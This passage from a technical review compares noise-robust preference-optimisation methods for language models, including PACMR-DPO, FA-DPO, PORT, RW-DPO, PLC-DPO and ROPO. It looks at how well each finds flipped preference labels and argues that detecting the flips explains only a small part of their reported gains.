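With 800 prompts, gaps of less than about five points could easily be due to chance. PACMR-DPO clearly leads Dr. DPO on TL;DR at 40% flips and on HH at 30%. The two are level on TL;DR at 30% and on HH at 40%. The six-point lead on TL;DR at 20% depends on the confidence threshold of 0.60, because PACMR-DPO's win rate fell to 54.6% at 0.55 and to 50.9% at 0.70.

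In the two columns where learned weights help most, MWN-DPO does about as well as PACMR-DPO, and both are about 10 points ahead of the fixed weight. The two methods share a weight network but train it on different signals, so their advantage probably comes from being able to adjust the shape of the rule. The consistency signal seems to be one of several that can be used to adjust it. The comparison probably also slightly understates how well clean labels work. Qu and colleagues sampled 256 pairs for TL;DR and 512 for HH from the training data, and reversed a label only when three language models all judged it to be wrong, so some errors probably remained.

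### A bias can be consistent

Consistency doesn't imply correctness. A model that always prefers the longer response ranks a pair the same way before and after the prompt is translated, because the responses haven't changed. A model that ignores the prompt does too. Both would achieve a very low outer loss in PACMR-DPO.

Qu and colleagues checked their premise with a DPO model they trained on the original labels, before adding any flips. The last two rows cover only pairs above the 0.60 confidence threshold.

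| | TL;DR | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs above the threshold | 70.9% | 56.3% |
| Same preference after translation | 94.1% | 97.2% |
| Preference matches the original label | 82.7% | 75.6% |

The HH predictions are more consistent than the TL;DR predictions and less accurate. On HH, 24.4% of the confident predictions contradict the label, but only 2.8% change after translation. At least 21.6% are therefore wrong in the same way on both prompts, so translation misses almost nine in ten of the errors. On TL;DR, it misses at least two-thirds. Some of these apparent errors are probably mistakes in the original labels rather than in the predictions. However, the test was favourable, because a model trained on flipped labels would make more mistakes.

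Qu and colleagues conclude that the signal is suitable because the pseudo-labels are much more accurate than chance. That is reasonable for the random flips in their experiments, because a model can fit random flips only by memorising individual pairs, and rewording the prompt may disturb what it has memorised. But translating the prompt won't disturb a preference for length or style that the model has learned from biased labels.

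### Predicting flips from features of the pair

FA-DPO, the method of Xu and colleagues, is meant for errors that do follow a pattern. It assumes that an annotator first forms a preference according to the Bradley-Terry model, and that distraction or some other outside factor then flips the label with a probability that depends on the pair:

flip probability ε = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₀)

Each h is a feature of the pair and each w is a learned number. The features are the average and the absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and implicit rewards. The reasoning is that long or unusual texts are harder to judge, and that responses with similar rewards are harder to choose between.

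The corrected loss is the exact probability of the label, as in UDPO and RW-DPO, with a separate flip probability for each pair:

FA-DPO loss = −log[(1 − ε) × σ(m) + ε × σ(−m)]

An ε above one half in FA-DPO turns the pull against the label, as a reliability below one half does in RW-DPO. When ε is 0.9, the pull is −0.40 at a margin of zero and −0.50 at a margin of +1. FA-DPO can therefore reverse a label that the model agrees with, which margin-based rules can rarely do. This would help when the model has already learned the mistake in the labels.

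However, the features stay the same when the two responses are swapped, so FA-DPO assigns the same flip probability whichever response is labelled as better. Suppose raters favour long responses, and one response in a pair is much longer than the other. A label preferring the short response is then very likely to be correct, while a label preferring the long one is doubtful. FA-DPO can learn that such pairs are more likely to be mislabelled, but not that the risk depends on which response the label prefers.

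Training starts with a warm-up for the flip model, then alternates between the flip model and the language model. Xu and colleagues prove that the language model reaches the clean optimum if the flip probabilities are right, and that the flip model converges quickly if the language model's preferences are right. Neither condition holds at the start of training. On Golden HH with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 97% to 99% with the warm-up and 77% to 85% without it.

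The table shows results for Pythia-1B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs that the implicit reward orders correctly, and the win rate is measured against the model before preference training.

| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 20% | Accuracy, 40% | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 20% | Win rate, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
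| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% | 67.0% | 56.4% | 64.4% |
| cDPO | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% | 66.7% | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| ROPO | 70.8% | 58.9% | 54.1% | 66.8% | 65.6% | 67.3% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% | 66.9% | 66.9% | 69.8% |

FA-DPO is about as accurate with 40% of labels flipped as with 20%, which suggests that the flips were easy to predict. Xu and colleagues used a randomly initialised model of the same form as FA-DPO's own to choose the flips, and flipped every pair to which it gave a probability of at least 0.8. The features therefore determined exactly which labels were wrong. To make the task harder, they let FA-DPO use only the length features, but its assumptions were still much closer to the truth than those of cDPO.

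The results without added flips are the best guide to real label noise. In those results, FA-DPO was 2.3 points more accurate than the best rival but had the same win rate as DPO. With added flips, its lead in win rate was also much smaller than its lead in accuracy. Its gains were greater on larger models. At 40% flips, its win rate was 68.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 56.1% for the best rival, and 59.0% on Mistral-7B, compared with 45.0%.

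### Weighting single tokens

All these methods treat a response as a unit, even though a rejected response may contain correct steps and a chosen one a false sentence. PORT, the method of Zhu and colleagues, gives each token position its own weight. The argument for it starts from the effect of a flip on the gradient. A correct label contributes −σ(−m) times the gradient of the margin, and a flipped label contributes +σ(m) times the same gradient. The two coefficients differ by exactly 1, so a flip probability of η shifts the expected gradient by

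bias = η × gradient of the margin

Lower weights reduce this bias, but they also distort the useful gradient from correct labels. Zhu and colleagues derive an upper bound for each effect. The weights that minimise the sum of the two bounds are proportional to

exp(−λ × η × size of the gradient at that token position)

Here λ sets the balance between the two effects. Tokens should count for less when the label is doubtful and their gradient is large. For equal random flips, weighting is guaranteed to reduce the bias only when η exceeds the model's average probability for the wrong label, which is one half at the start of training. At a flip rate of 20%, the guarantee requires typical margins of about 1.4.

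Nobody knows η for a given pair, and the gradient of every token is expensive to compute. PORT therefore ranks all the tokens in a batch by their probability, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compares the two responses position by position:

weight = γ × exp(−ρ × (rank of the rejected token − rank of the chosen token))

Across 8,752 tokens, this gap in rank had a correlation of 0.45 with the quantity it replaces, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Comparing tokens by position is also crude. "Canberra" and "Sydney" both follow "The capital of Australia is", but the two answers then diverge, so the tenth token of one is unrelated to the tenth token of the other.

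Token weights can't correct a label that is wrong for the whole pair. Suppose the label marks the Sydney answer as chosen, and the ranks are 0.9 for "Canberra" and 0.3 for "Sydney". With γ at 1.5 and ρ at 0.3, the values used in the experiments, the weight at that position is 1.25, which is 70% of the 1.80 it would be if the label were correct. Because every weight is positive, every position still pushes the model towards the wrong answer. With these settings, all weights lie between 1.11 and 2.02, so PORT never comes close to dropping a pair.

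PORT also applies its weights inside the margin, which changes the gradient coefficient. If every position had the weights in this example, a flipped pair with an unweighted margin of −3 would influence the gradient about 150 times as strongly as a correct pair at +3, compared with twenty times in plain DPO. In practice, PORT's unweighted margins may not grow as large. Token weights seem better suited to correctly labelled pairs in which a response has one bad sentence, but the experiments flipped whole labels.

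PORT nevertheless did well in those experiments. The table gives win rates against the starting model after training on Anthropic HH, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Method | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.3% | 56.8% | 53.4% |
| Dr. DPO | 65.1% | 63.5% | 61.8% |
| PORT | 68.5% | 67.6% | 65.9% |

These figures come from only 100 prompts, so PORT's lead over Dr. DPO amounts to about four responses. On the same prompts, with 40% of labels flipped, a classifier rated 53% of PORT's responses as safe, compared with 48% of Dr. DPO's. A response could be rated safe without being good. For example, when asked how to push a sister into a river, the PORT model rambled about Mother's Day, and the classifier counted this as harmless. With 30% of labels flipped on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, PORT won 67.6% of comparisons on LLaMA2-7B and 53.6% on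 Qwen3-4B. SamS, which chooses the pairs to train on in each batch, won 64.8% and 53.8%.

Part of the gain may come from the larger scale of the weights rather than from differences between tokens. A uniform weight of 1.5 is equivalent to raising β from 0.1 to 0.15, and the other methods kept a β of 0.1. When Zhu and colleagues tuned the settings, raising γ from 0.5 to 1.5 increased the validation score from 0.092 to 0.309, while changing ρ at the best γ moved it only between 0.265 and 0.309. They didn't test a ρ of zero, which would have kept the larger scale and removed the differences between tokens.

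## How well weights separate noisy from clean pairs

Every weighting method depends on a guess about which labels are wrong. With one label per pair, that guess has limited accuracy, even for someone who knows exactly how strongly people prefer one response to the other.

### What one label can reveal

Luo and colleagues calculated that, when a label is as likely to be flipped as not, the lowest possible error rate for detecting flips at a true margin d is 1 / (1 + e^|d|). An unflipped label favours the better response with probability σ(|d|), and a flipped one with probability σ(−|d|). The best rule is therefore to flag every label that favours the worse response. This rule errs when a careful rater really did prefer the worse response, whether the label was left unflipped and is wrongly flagged, or was flipped to favour the better response and is missed.

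The rule's error rate doesn't depend on how common flips are, but the accuracy of its flags does. The last column below assumes 20% of labels are flipped.

| True margin | Error rate of the rule | Share of flips it flags | Share of its flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 40% |
| 2 | 12% | 88% | 65% |
| 3 | 5% | 95% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 99% | 97% |

At this flip rate and a margin of 1, flagging no pairs would be more accurate, with an error rate of 20%. Flagging improves accuracy only when the margin exceeds 1.39, the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2.

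Finding every flip in a dataset is much harder. Luo and colleagues prove that it is possible, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of pairs n grows, if every true margin is at least (1 + ε) × log n for some fixed ε above zero. At that margin, the chance of a mistake on any one pair is at most 1/n^(1+ε). Adding this up over all n pairs, the chance of any mistake is at most 1/n^ε. For 20,000 pairs, log n is 9.9, and if every margin were exactly that large, the best rule would still make one mistake on average. With an ε of 0.5, every margin must be at least 14.9, and the chance of any mistake is below 1%.

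The theorem also has a converse. If a fixed share of the pairs has margins below some limit, the chance of finding every flip falls to zero as the dataset grows. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 pairs have a margin of 5. The chance of classifying any one of them correctly is 99.3%, but the chance of classifying all 1,000 correctly is about 0.1%.

A margin of 10 means that a careful rater would pick the worse response about once in 22,000 times. Some factual questions may come close to that, but a pair that divides people 60 to 40 has a margin of 0.41. Recovering every flipped label is therefore unrealistic, and a method can at best find those on clear-cut pairs. Evidence beyond the pair's own label, such as a second rating or the annotator's record, can raise this limit.

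### When RW-DPO provably finds the flips

In practice, a method has to estimate the margins from the same labels it is checking. Luo and colleagues prove that RW-DPO can do this in a simplified model, where a pair's true margin is a sum of a fixed number of features, each multiplied by an unknown coefficient. As the dataset grows, the share of flips RW-DPO misses and the share of clean pairs it flags both approach zero, even though the flip rate stays the same.

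The proof links the two steps of the algorithm. If the estimated coefficients have nearly the right proportions, the estimated margins have the right sign except on pairs whose margins are close to zero, so RW-DPO assigns the right reliabilities to the other pairs. If most reliabilities are right, the next estimate of the coefficients puts few pairs in the wrong order.

The main assumptions are strong:

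- Every label is either fully reliable or fully flipped, which leaves out ties.
- Typical margins grow faster than log n, and few pairs have margins near zero.
- The initial DPO fit already points in nearly the right direction.
- RW-DPO's cut for discounting a pair shrinks towards zero.

The assumption that margins grow with the dataset is the least realistic, because collecting more preferences doesn't make them stronger. The requirement for a good initial fit is also a serious limitation, since flips that follow a pattern can violate it. The theorem doesn't show that extra passes help, because it covers only a fixed number of passes and its error bound more than triples with each one.

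None of the experimental settings satisfies the theorem's condition on the cut. An extension covers a setting that reverses labels in simulations, but no result covers the setting used for the language model. The theory explains how the method could succeed, but measurements are needed to show how well it does.

### Flags in simulated data

Three measures describe how well a method flags flipped pairs. The detection rate is the share of flipped pairs that the method flags. The swamping rate is the share of clean pairs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are flipped. A method can reach a detection rate of 100% by flagging every pair, so the detection rate means little without the other two measures.

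Luo and colleagues simulated data from their simplified model and flipped 5% or 10% of labels, choosing only pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5.

| Method | Detection | Swamping | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RW-DPO | 95% | 0.8% | 91% |
| PLC-DPO | 99% | 15% | 35% |
| A separate shift for each pair, as in R3M | 99% | 35% | 19% |
| Trimming the pairs with the highest loss | 94% | 0.4% | 95% |

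RW-DPO is far more precise than PLC-DPO at flagging noisy pairs. PLC-DPO doesn't make explicit decisions, so Luo and colleagues counted a pair as flagged when its flip share was the largest of the three. PLC-DPO's high swamping rate is consistent with the way it subtracts the mean margin.

Trimming, the idea behind ROPO's filter, did at least as well as RW-DPO. When Luo and colleagues varied the smallest margin at which flips could occur, trimming was more precise at three of the four values. But in a separate test without flips, its estimate of the coefficients had four times the error of RW-DPO's.

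The test was favourable to all the methods because flips occurred only where the theoretical error rate is below 3%, and the researchers tuned every method on a fifth of the pairs with correct labels. When flips could occur at margins as low as 1.5, RW-DPO's detection rate fell to 70% and its precision to 83%. With settings that allow full reversal, it reversed only 27% of those flips, but 98% of its reversals were correct.

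### Flags in language models

The results were much weaker on a real language model. In their test with random flips, Luo and colleagues recorded which of the 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs RW-DPO flagged during the second pass through the data.

| Labels flipped | Detection | Swamping | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 11% | 24% |
| 20% | 31% | 11% | 40% |
| 30% | 30% | 13% | 50% |

Random flags would have a precision of 10%, 20% and 30%, so RW-DPO is about twice as precise as chance. With 20% of labels flipped, it flagged roughly 1,220 flipped pairs and 1,810 clean ones, and left about 2,750 flipped pairs at full weight. The true precision may be somewhat higher, because "clean" only means that the researchers didn't flip the label. UltraFeedback already contained errors and ties, and some of the flags counted as false were probably on those pairs.

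With 20% of labels flipped, Cho and colleagues report an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.731 for PLC-DPO. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair has a higher flip share than a randomly chosen unflipped one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The average flip share was 0.473 on flipped pairs and 0.197 on the others. RW-DPO's detection and swamping rates at the same flip rate would correspond to an AUC of about 0.69 if its scores for flipped and unflipped pairs were normally distributed with equal spread. The two methods may therefore be about equally good at ranking pairs, though the experiments differ in other ways.

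Luo and colleagues report a much less favourable result for PLC-DPO. They added up all the weight it places on reversed labels. At flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, flipped pairs received 10%, 20% and 30% of that total, the same shares they would receive if PLC-DPO spread its corrections at random. For RW-DPO, the shares at the same flip rates were 26%, 43% and 51%.

The timing of the measurements may explain much of the disagreement. Cho and colleagues accumulated their scores during training, which normally makes one pass through the data, so the model scored each pair before learning its label. Luo and colleagues recomputed PLC-DPO's weights from the final model after two passes, when it may have memorised many of the flipped labels. Their figures for RW-DPO use weights computed during the second pass, which gives RW-DPO an advantage in the comparison.

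GAPO's weights separate noisy from clean pairs only slightly. In a test with 20% random flips, Cho and colleagues found that flipped pairs had on average 16.9% less weight than clean ones by the end of the first pass. The flipped pairs therefore supplied about 17% of the total weight instead of 20%. Even among the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, only 30.1% were flipped, compared with 16.9% of the fifth with the highest. The remaining three-fifths must average 17.7%, so the weights hardly distinguish flipped from clean pairs outside the lowest fifth.

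GAPO would favour flipped pairs whose gradients oppose the batch average, but these seem rare, since 99.4% of pairs had gradients that pointed at least partly in the same direction as the average. The GAPO paper doesn't present the weight as a noise detector.

Ties are harder to detect than flips. Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores, then applied PLC-DPO's rule using a model trained on the original data. The tie share averaged 0.094 on these ties and 0.084 on other pairs, with an AUC of 0.619. The flip share indicated ties better, with an AUC of 0.659. On MultiPref, the tie share rose from 0.081 when annotators agreed to 0.100 when most chose a tie. These differences are statistically clear but too small to identify individual ties.

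The type of noise also determines whether filtering can help. In their 2024 simulations, Gao and colleagues removed low-confidence pairs, but this did not change the noise rate when every label was equally likely to be flipped. These flips are as common on clear pairs as on close ones, so a filter based only on the clarity of the preference removes equal proportions of flipped and correct labels. Filtering did help with their stochastic and Gaussian noise, which mostly affects close pairs.

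### Hard pairs and wrong labels

Suppose one response solves a mathematics problem correctly in clumsy prose, while the other is fluent but has a sign error. A small model may score the fluent response higher. The margin is then negative when the label correctly marks the first response as chosen, so the pair looks flipped, and positive when the label really is flipped, so the pair looks clean.

PLC-DPO separated flipped from clean pairs poorly when Cho and colleagues placed the flips on hard pairs. With 5% of labels flipped, the AUC was 0.293, far below the 0.5 expected by chance, so PLC-DPO tended to rate flipped pairs as cleaner than the others. It judged 26% of all pairs most likely to be flipped, about five times the true share. The AUC was 0.493 at 20% flips and 0.592 at 30%. The average flip share does rise with the flip rate, as Cho and colleagues emphasise, but at low rates it rises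 on the wrong pairs. The AUC of 0.731 therefore doesn't carry over to flips concentrated on hard pairs.

Researchers disagree about whether hard pairs are worth training on. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that training on pairs beyond a model's ability harms it even when the labels are correct. They leave a pair out of training and define its difficulty by the training step after which its margin stays above 0.4. Models learned 300 such pairs in much the same order across 40 runs with different models and data samples.

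Tracking every step takes a lot of compute, but the DPO loss on held-out data can serve as a substitute. It is measured by training models on one half of the data, calculating the loss on the other half, and averaging over three random splits. This loss had a correlation of about 0.93 with the learning step. Across four models, training on the easier half of UltraFeedback gave better results than training on all of it.

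To check whether the hard pairs were mislabelled, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40%. Performance still fell when training reached those pairs, so they conclude that label noise isn't the main cause. This result rules out nearly all of the labels being wrong, but a substantial minority could still have been. If 30% were wrong, reversing every label would make the other 70% wrong. They ran the test on a small, carefully curated dataset rather than on UltraFeedback, where hard pairs hurt performance more and where they acknowledge that some labels are wrong.

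The better evidence comes from comparing model sizes. The best share of the curated data for training rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. Whether a label is wrong doesn't depend on model size, so some of the pairs that harmed the small model were probably labelled correctly but too difficult for it. Better ranking by the larger models could also explain part of the increase.

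Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest*, also drop the hardest pairs. They argue that ambiguous pairs dominate the gradient when the reference model is poorly aligned with human preferences. They report toxicity of between 2.3% and 2.6% with their method, RAPPO, compared with 6.3% under DPO. This improvement doesn't show how many of the dropped labels were wrong, because removing either flipped pairs or overly difficult ones could produce it.

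*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) recommends almost the opposite. It calculates margins with a separate model already trained on preferences, and keeps only the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins. It argues that pairs with margins near zero have large gradients and so teach the model more. This argument assumes that margins aren't negative, but the method ranks pairs from the most negative margin upwards. If the separate model contradicts at least a tenth of the labels, every selected pair is one that RW-DPO might discount and ROPO would probably drop.

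Cho and colleagues found that the Skywork reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels in a sample of UltraFeedback, so many low-margin pairs may be mislabelled. But when Qi and colleagues trained a reward model on the tenth of the Skywork preference dataset with the lowest margins, it scored 75.9% on RewardBench, compared with 71.9% for a random tenth and 78.1% for the full dataset. If most of the selected labels had been wrong, the score should have been below 50%, so most pairs with very low margins seem to be correctly labelled, at least in this dataset.

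The evidence from DPO training is weaker. The selected tenth beat a random tenth by 0.9 to 1.3 points in length-controlled win rate on each of four datasets. With 805 prompts, any one of these gaps could be due to chance, although all four favour the selected pairs. On Skywork, a random tenth also beat the full dataset (19.6% against 18.1%), so part of the selected tenth's advantage over the full dataset comes from using less data.

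The two recommendations don't directly conflict, because difficulty depends on the dataset and on the model that measures it. Gao and colleagues rank the pairs with the same kind of model they train, while Qi and colleagues rank them with a stronger one. Neither group added known flips to its data, so neither can say what share of its low-margin pairs was mislabelled. A low margin alone is therefore poor grounds for a weighting method to reverse a label.

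### When a model checks its own labels

A margin provides no evidence of whether a label is correct when the label came from that same margin. In DICE, for example, the margin of a newly labelled pair is positive by construction. If the rejected response is actually better, RW-DPO using that model still gives the label full reliability, and Dr. DPO gives it more weight than a correct human label with a negative margin.

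Further training can expose some of these mistakes. Each round of DICE starts with all margins at zero, and if one label contradicts the general pattern, training on the other pairs may push its margin below zero. But this won't happen when the model has a consistent bias, such as favouring long responses, because most of the other labels then contain the same error.

A model can also confirm its own mistakes on human labels, if a method reverses a correct label because the model contradicts it. Cho and colleagues call this self-confirmation and ran four checks for it on PLC-DPO:

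- With 20% of labels flipped, the flip share still separated flipped from unflipped pairs at the end of training, with the AUC of 0.731.
- On 8,000 pairs that were left out of training and had no added flips, the flip share predicted where the Skywork reward model would disagree with the label, with an AUC of 0.779.
- Extending the initial period of plain DPO from 7% to 30% of training hardly changed the separation, with an AUC of 0.734.
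- The first fifth of training accounted for only 1.9% of all correction, so early guesses had little direct influence.

These checks are good evidence that PLC-DPO doesn't simply amplify random early mistakes. They are less informative about errors the model learns from the labels, because random flips have no pattern to learn and a longer period of plain DPO gives the model more time to learn a bias in the data. Corrections late in training still rely on what the model learned earlier.

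Agreement with Skywork is the strongest check because that model was not used in training. But the two models may share biases. If both score long answers too highly, both will treat a correct preference for a short answer as an error. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin can be misleading when the trained model and the reference model share systematic errors. A more direct test would flip labels according to a feature such as length and measure whether the flip share still identifies the flipped labels.

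In a related simulation, Luo and colleagues made label flips depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference. They measured error as the angle between the learned and true coefficients, where 0° means the directions match exactly. With 20% of labels flipped, the error was 24° for DPO and 22° for RW-DPO, compared with 9° for training on the correct labels. RW-DPO removed less than a fifth of the error added by the flips. With 40% flipped, the error was 58° for DPO and 59° for RW-DPO.

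Patterned errors can also make a weighting method worse than no weighting. In the GAPO experiments, Cho and colleagues trained a model on dialogues after selectively flipping labels to favour shorter responses. With 20% or more of the labels flipped, Dr. DPO was less accurate on test pairs than plain DPO. One would expect this if the model had learned the bias and the weights then favoured labels that matched the bias. GAPO, whose weights don't depend directly on whether the model agrees with the label, remained the most accurate method in the test.

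## Whether separating the pairs explains the gains

When RW-DPO trains a language model, it flags fewer than a third of the flipped pairs, and at best half of its flags are right. Yet models that it trained on flipped labels beat a DPO model trained on the original labels. The usual argument for reweighting explains such results in five steps:

1. Flipped labels make the trained model worse.
2. Reweighting wins back what they cost.
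3. It does so by separating flipped pairs from clean ones.
4. The gains hold for other data, models and judges.
5. They also hold for labels inferred from users' behaviour or a model's scores.

Flipped labels reduce performance, and some reweighting methods reach higher win rates on flipped data. It is much less clear that the improvement comes from identifying the flipped pairs.

### What flipped labels cost

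Papers on robust training often repeat a warning from Gao and colleagues that 10 more points of noise can lower win rate by 30 points. *ROPO* and Cao and colleagues both give a version of it without saying that it applies only at high noise rates. Below a noise rate of 30%, each further 10 points of noise lowered win rate by less than 10 points. The losses of 20 to 30 points came above 40%. At 45%, the trained model still beat the model it started from more than half the time, and training made it worse only at 50%.

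Theory predicts a curve of this shape. Randomly flipping every label with the same probability η multiplies the better response's lead by 1 − 2η, which is 0.8 at a flip rate of 10%, 0.6 at 20%, 0.2 at 40% and 0 at 50%. Raising the flip rate by 10 points therefore removes a quarter of the remaining lead when the rate starts at 10%, and all of it when the rate starts at 40%.

Luo and colleagues measured a gentler decline. DPO's win rate fell by about 4 points with the first 10% of labels flipped, another 4 with the second 10%, and another 7 with the third. This fits the lower part of the earlier curve, though the two studies measured different things.

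| | Gao and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | T5, 0.77 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters |
| Source of the true labels | An 11-billion-parameter reward model | UltraFeedback's own labels |
| Comparison model | The model before preference training | DPO trained on unflipped labels |
| Judge | The reward model that set the true labels | Skywork, a separate reward model |
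| Highest flip rate | 50% | 30% |

In the older design, the labels are perfect at a noise rate of zero because the judge wrote them. UltraFeedback already contains errors, and random flips correct some of them. If 15% of its labels were initially wrong, flipping 30% at random would raise the error rate to 36%, an increase of 21 points rather than 30.

The harm from flipped labels also depends on the task. *ROPO* tested DPO on models with 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge. Flipping 20% of labels lowered Mistral's score by 1.5 points on a set of general instructions and Llama 2's score by 14.4 points on summaries of Reddit posts.

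Gao and colleagues also tried some simple remedies. A larger β, which holds the model closer to the reference, didn't help and sometimes made results worse. More dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, clearly made them worse. When errors clustered on close pairs, filtering out pairs on which the reward model's confidence was below 80% improved the results, even though it removed more than half the data. But the filter used the same scores that defined the true labels, and no developer has those scores.

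### What reweighting recovers

Luo and colleagues compared methods against DPO trained on unflipped labels, and the next table gives the win rates. Each is an average over three runs. The researchers gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate, which a developer wouldn't know.

| Method | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
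| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

cDPO did worse than no correction at all, and rDPO won back about a third of the loss at a flip rate of 30%. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO did far better, but "recovery" is an odd word for their results. Undoing every flip would bring DPO back to 50%, and both methods finish above that, including when nobody has flipped anything. A win rate that stays near 54% at every flip rate looks more like a ceiling that both methods reach than like repaired damage.

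The odd pattern is clearer in Luo and colleagues' second measure, which is how often each model's implicit reward correctly ordered held-out pairs with unflipped labels.

| Method, 30% flipped | Win rate | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 29.9% | 66.9% |
| DPO | 34.5% | 65.3% |
| rDPO | 40.0% | 64.3% |
| PLC-DPO | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| RW-DPO | 55.1% | 61.2% |

The ranking is almost exactly reversed. If the weights had restored the preferences in the original labels, accuracy should have risen along with the win rate. RW-DPO's accuracy fell from 65.1% with no added flips to 61.2% at a flip rate of 30%, while plain DPO's fell by only 1.4 points. The held-out labels contain errors of their own, and a model can write better responses without ranking other models' responses better, but these methods did not improve agreement with the clean labels.

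Training on the unflipped data for one pass instead of two lowered DPO's win rate by 12 points, to 37.8%, almost as large a drop as flipping 30% of the labels caused. The length of training also changes where the robust methods gain most.

| Gain over DPO, in points | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RW-DPO, one pass | 11.0 | 12.6 | 10.0 | 5.2 |
| PLC-DPO, one pass | 10.7 | 11.2 | 10.1 | 6.2 |
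| RW-DPO, two passes | 2.8 | 7.5 | 12.0 | 20.6 |
| PLC-DPO, two passes | 3.8 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 19.5 |

After two passes, the gain grows with the flip rate, as expected if the methods work by dealing with flips. After one pass, however, the gain is smallest at the highest flip rate. The shorter RW-DPO runs used a different cut, but PLC-DPO shows the same pattern with unchanged settings.

*ROPO* has a similar result for Llama 2 on Reddit summaries. After one pass, its method led DPO by 25 points with no added flips and by 16 points with 20% of pairs flipped. After three passes with 20% flipped, it led by 39 points. In both studies, a large early gain does not depend on added flips, but a later gain does.

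Luo and colleagues say the first pass was weak because the weights need a trained model. That explains the small gain at 30%, but not the 11-point gain on unflipped labels.

### Evidence that finding the flips matters

The best evidence for separation comes from an ablation, a test that removes one part of a method at a time. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with several reduced versions of PLC-DPO and compared each with plain DPO, using average win rates over four sets of prompts.

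| Version | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| Full PLC-DPO | 59.0% |
| Without the tie loss | 57.6% |
| Without standardised margins | 57.5% |
| Discounts doubtful pairs, never reverses them | 53.4% |
| Without reversal | 51.6% |
| Only rescales the margins | 51.2% |
| Without the warm-up and the confidence gate | 48.9% |

Reversal adds about 7 points here, and the full method scored higher than the version without it on all four sets. The tie loss adds little. The gate may matter more than the warm-up, because in a separate test a 7-billion-parameter model trained without warm-up still had a 57.9% win rate.

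The ablation has two weaknesses as evidence for separation. Cho and colleagues chose the four sets because the full method "shows the clearest component-level trend" on them, and its average over all seven sets is 54.2%. More seriously, they ran the ablation on UltraFeedback without flipping any labels themselves, so it shows that reversing some pairs in training raises the win rate, but not that those pairs were mislabelled.

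Tests with added noise address this question more directly. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on Nectar and ORPO-mix, two preference datasets that they consider fairly clean. On the original labels, PLC-DPO was about level with DPO, with win rates of 50.0% and 50.9% against it. When they flipped 20% of the labels, its win rates against DPO trained on the same flipped data rose to 56.5% and 60.5%, and at 30% to 72.3% and 69.5%. PLC-DPO's lead over DPO also grew when they added tied pairs to UltraFeedback, from 8.3 points with no ties to 18.5 points with 30% ties.

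On these two clean datasets, the method gains nothing over DPO until the labels get worse, as the argument predicts. But DPO degrades as labels get worse, so any method that degrades less will increasingly outperform DPO, whether that method identifies the bad pairs or only limits how much each pair can influence the model.

### Why the flags can't carry most of the gain

A rough calculation shows how much RW-DPO's flags could contribute. At a flip rate of 20%, it flagged 31% of the flipped pairs and 11% of the others. If the flagged pairs had no influence on training, 16.4% of the remaining labels would still be wrong. DPO won 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped and 41.7% with 20%. Interpolating between these results, it should win about 43.2% with 16.4% flipped, which is 1.5 points more than with 20%.

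| Labels flipped | Still wrong if every flagged pair is dropped | Expected gain for DPO | RW-DPO's actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.9% | 0.8 points | 7.5 points |
| 20% | 16.4% | 1.5 points | 12.0 points |
| 30% | 25.7% | 3.1 points | 20.6 points |

On this estimate, removing flips accounts for about an eighth of the gain. The true share could be larger if RW-DPO catches the most harmful flips, or smaller because flagged pairs kept some influence. At a flip rate of 20%, RW-DPO removed only 4% of the total weight. This implies a reliability of roughly 0.74 for the average flagged pair, which therefore kept about half its influence.

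PLC-DPO seems to further strengthen the case against separation as the explanation for the gains. Luo and colleagues found that its reversed weight was spread over flipped and unflipped pairs at chance. The total reversed weight was about three times as large as RW-DPO's correction, yet the two methods had the same win rate. If that is right, it doesn't matter at all whether the reversed weight falls on flipped pairs.

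But this finding conflicts with PLC-DPO's detection score of 0.731, probably because that score comes from the finished model. The averages that Cho and colleagues recorded during training imply that, at a flip rate of 20%, flipped pairs held 38% of the total flip share, which is close to the 43% of RW-DPO's correction that went to them. The two methods may therefore have targeted flipped pairs about equally well, and the equal win rates are weaker evidence than they seem. Even so, about 60% of each method's correction went to unflipped pairs.

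The ablation in *ROPO* points to the same conclusion. It trained Mistral on UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 compared its responses with those of an older OpenAI model.

| Version | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| ROPO's loss only | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| Loss and filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
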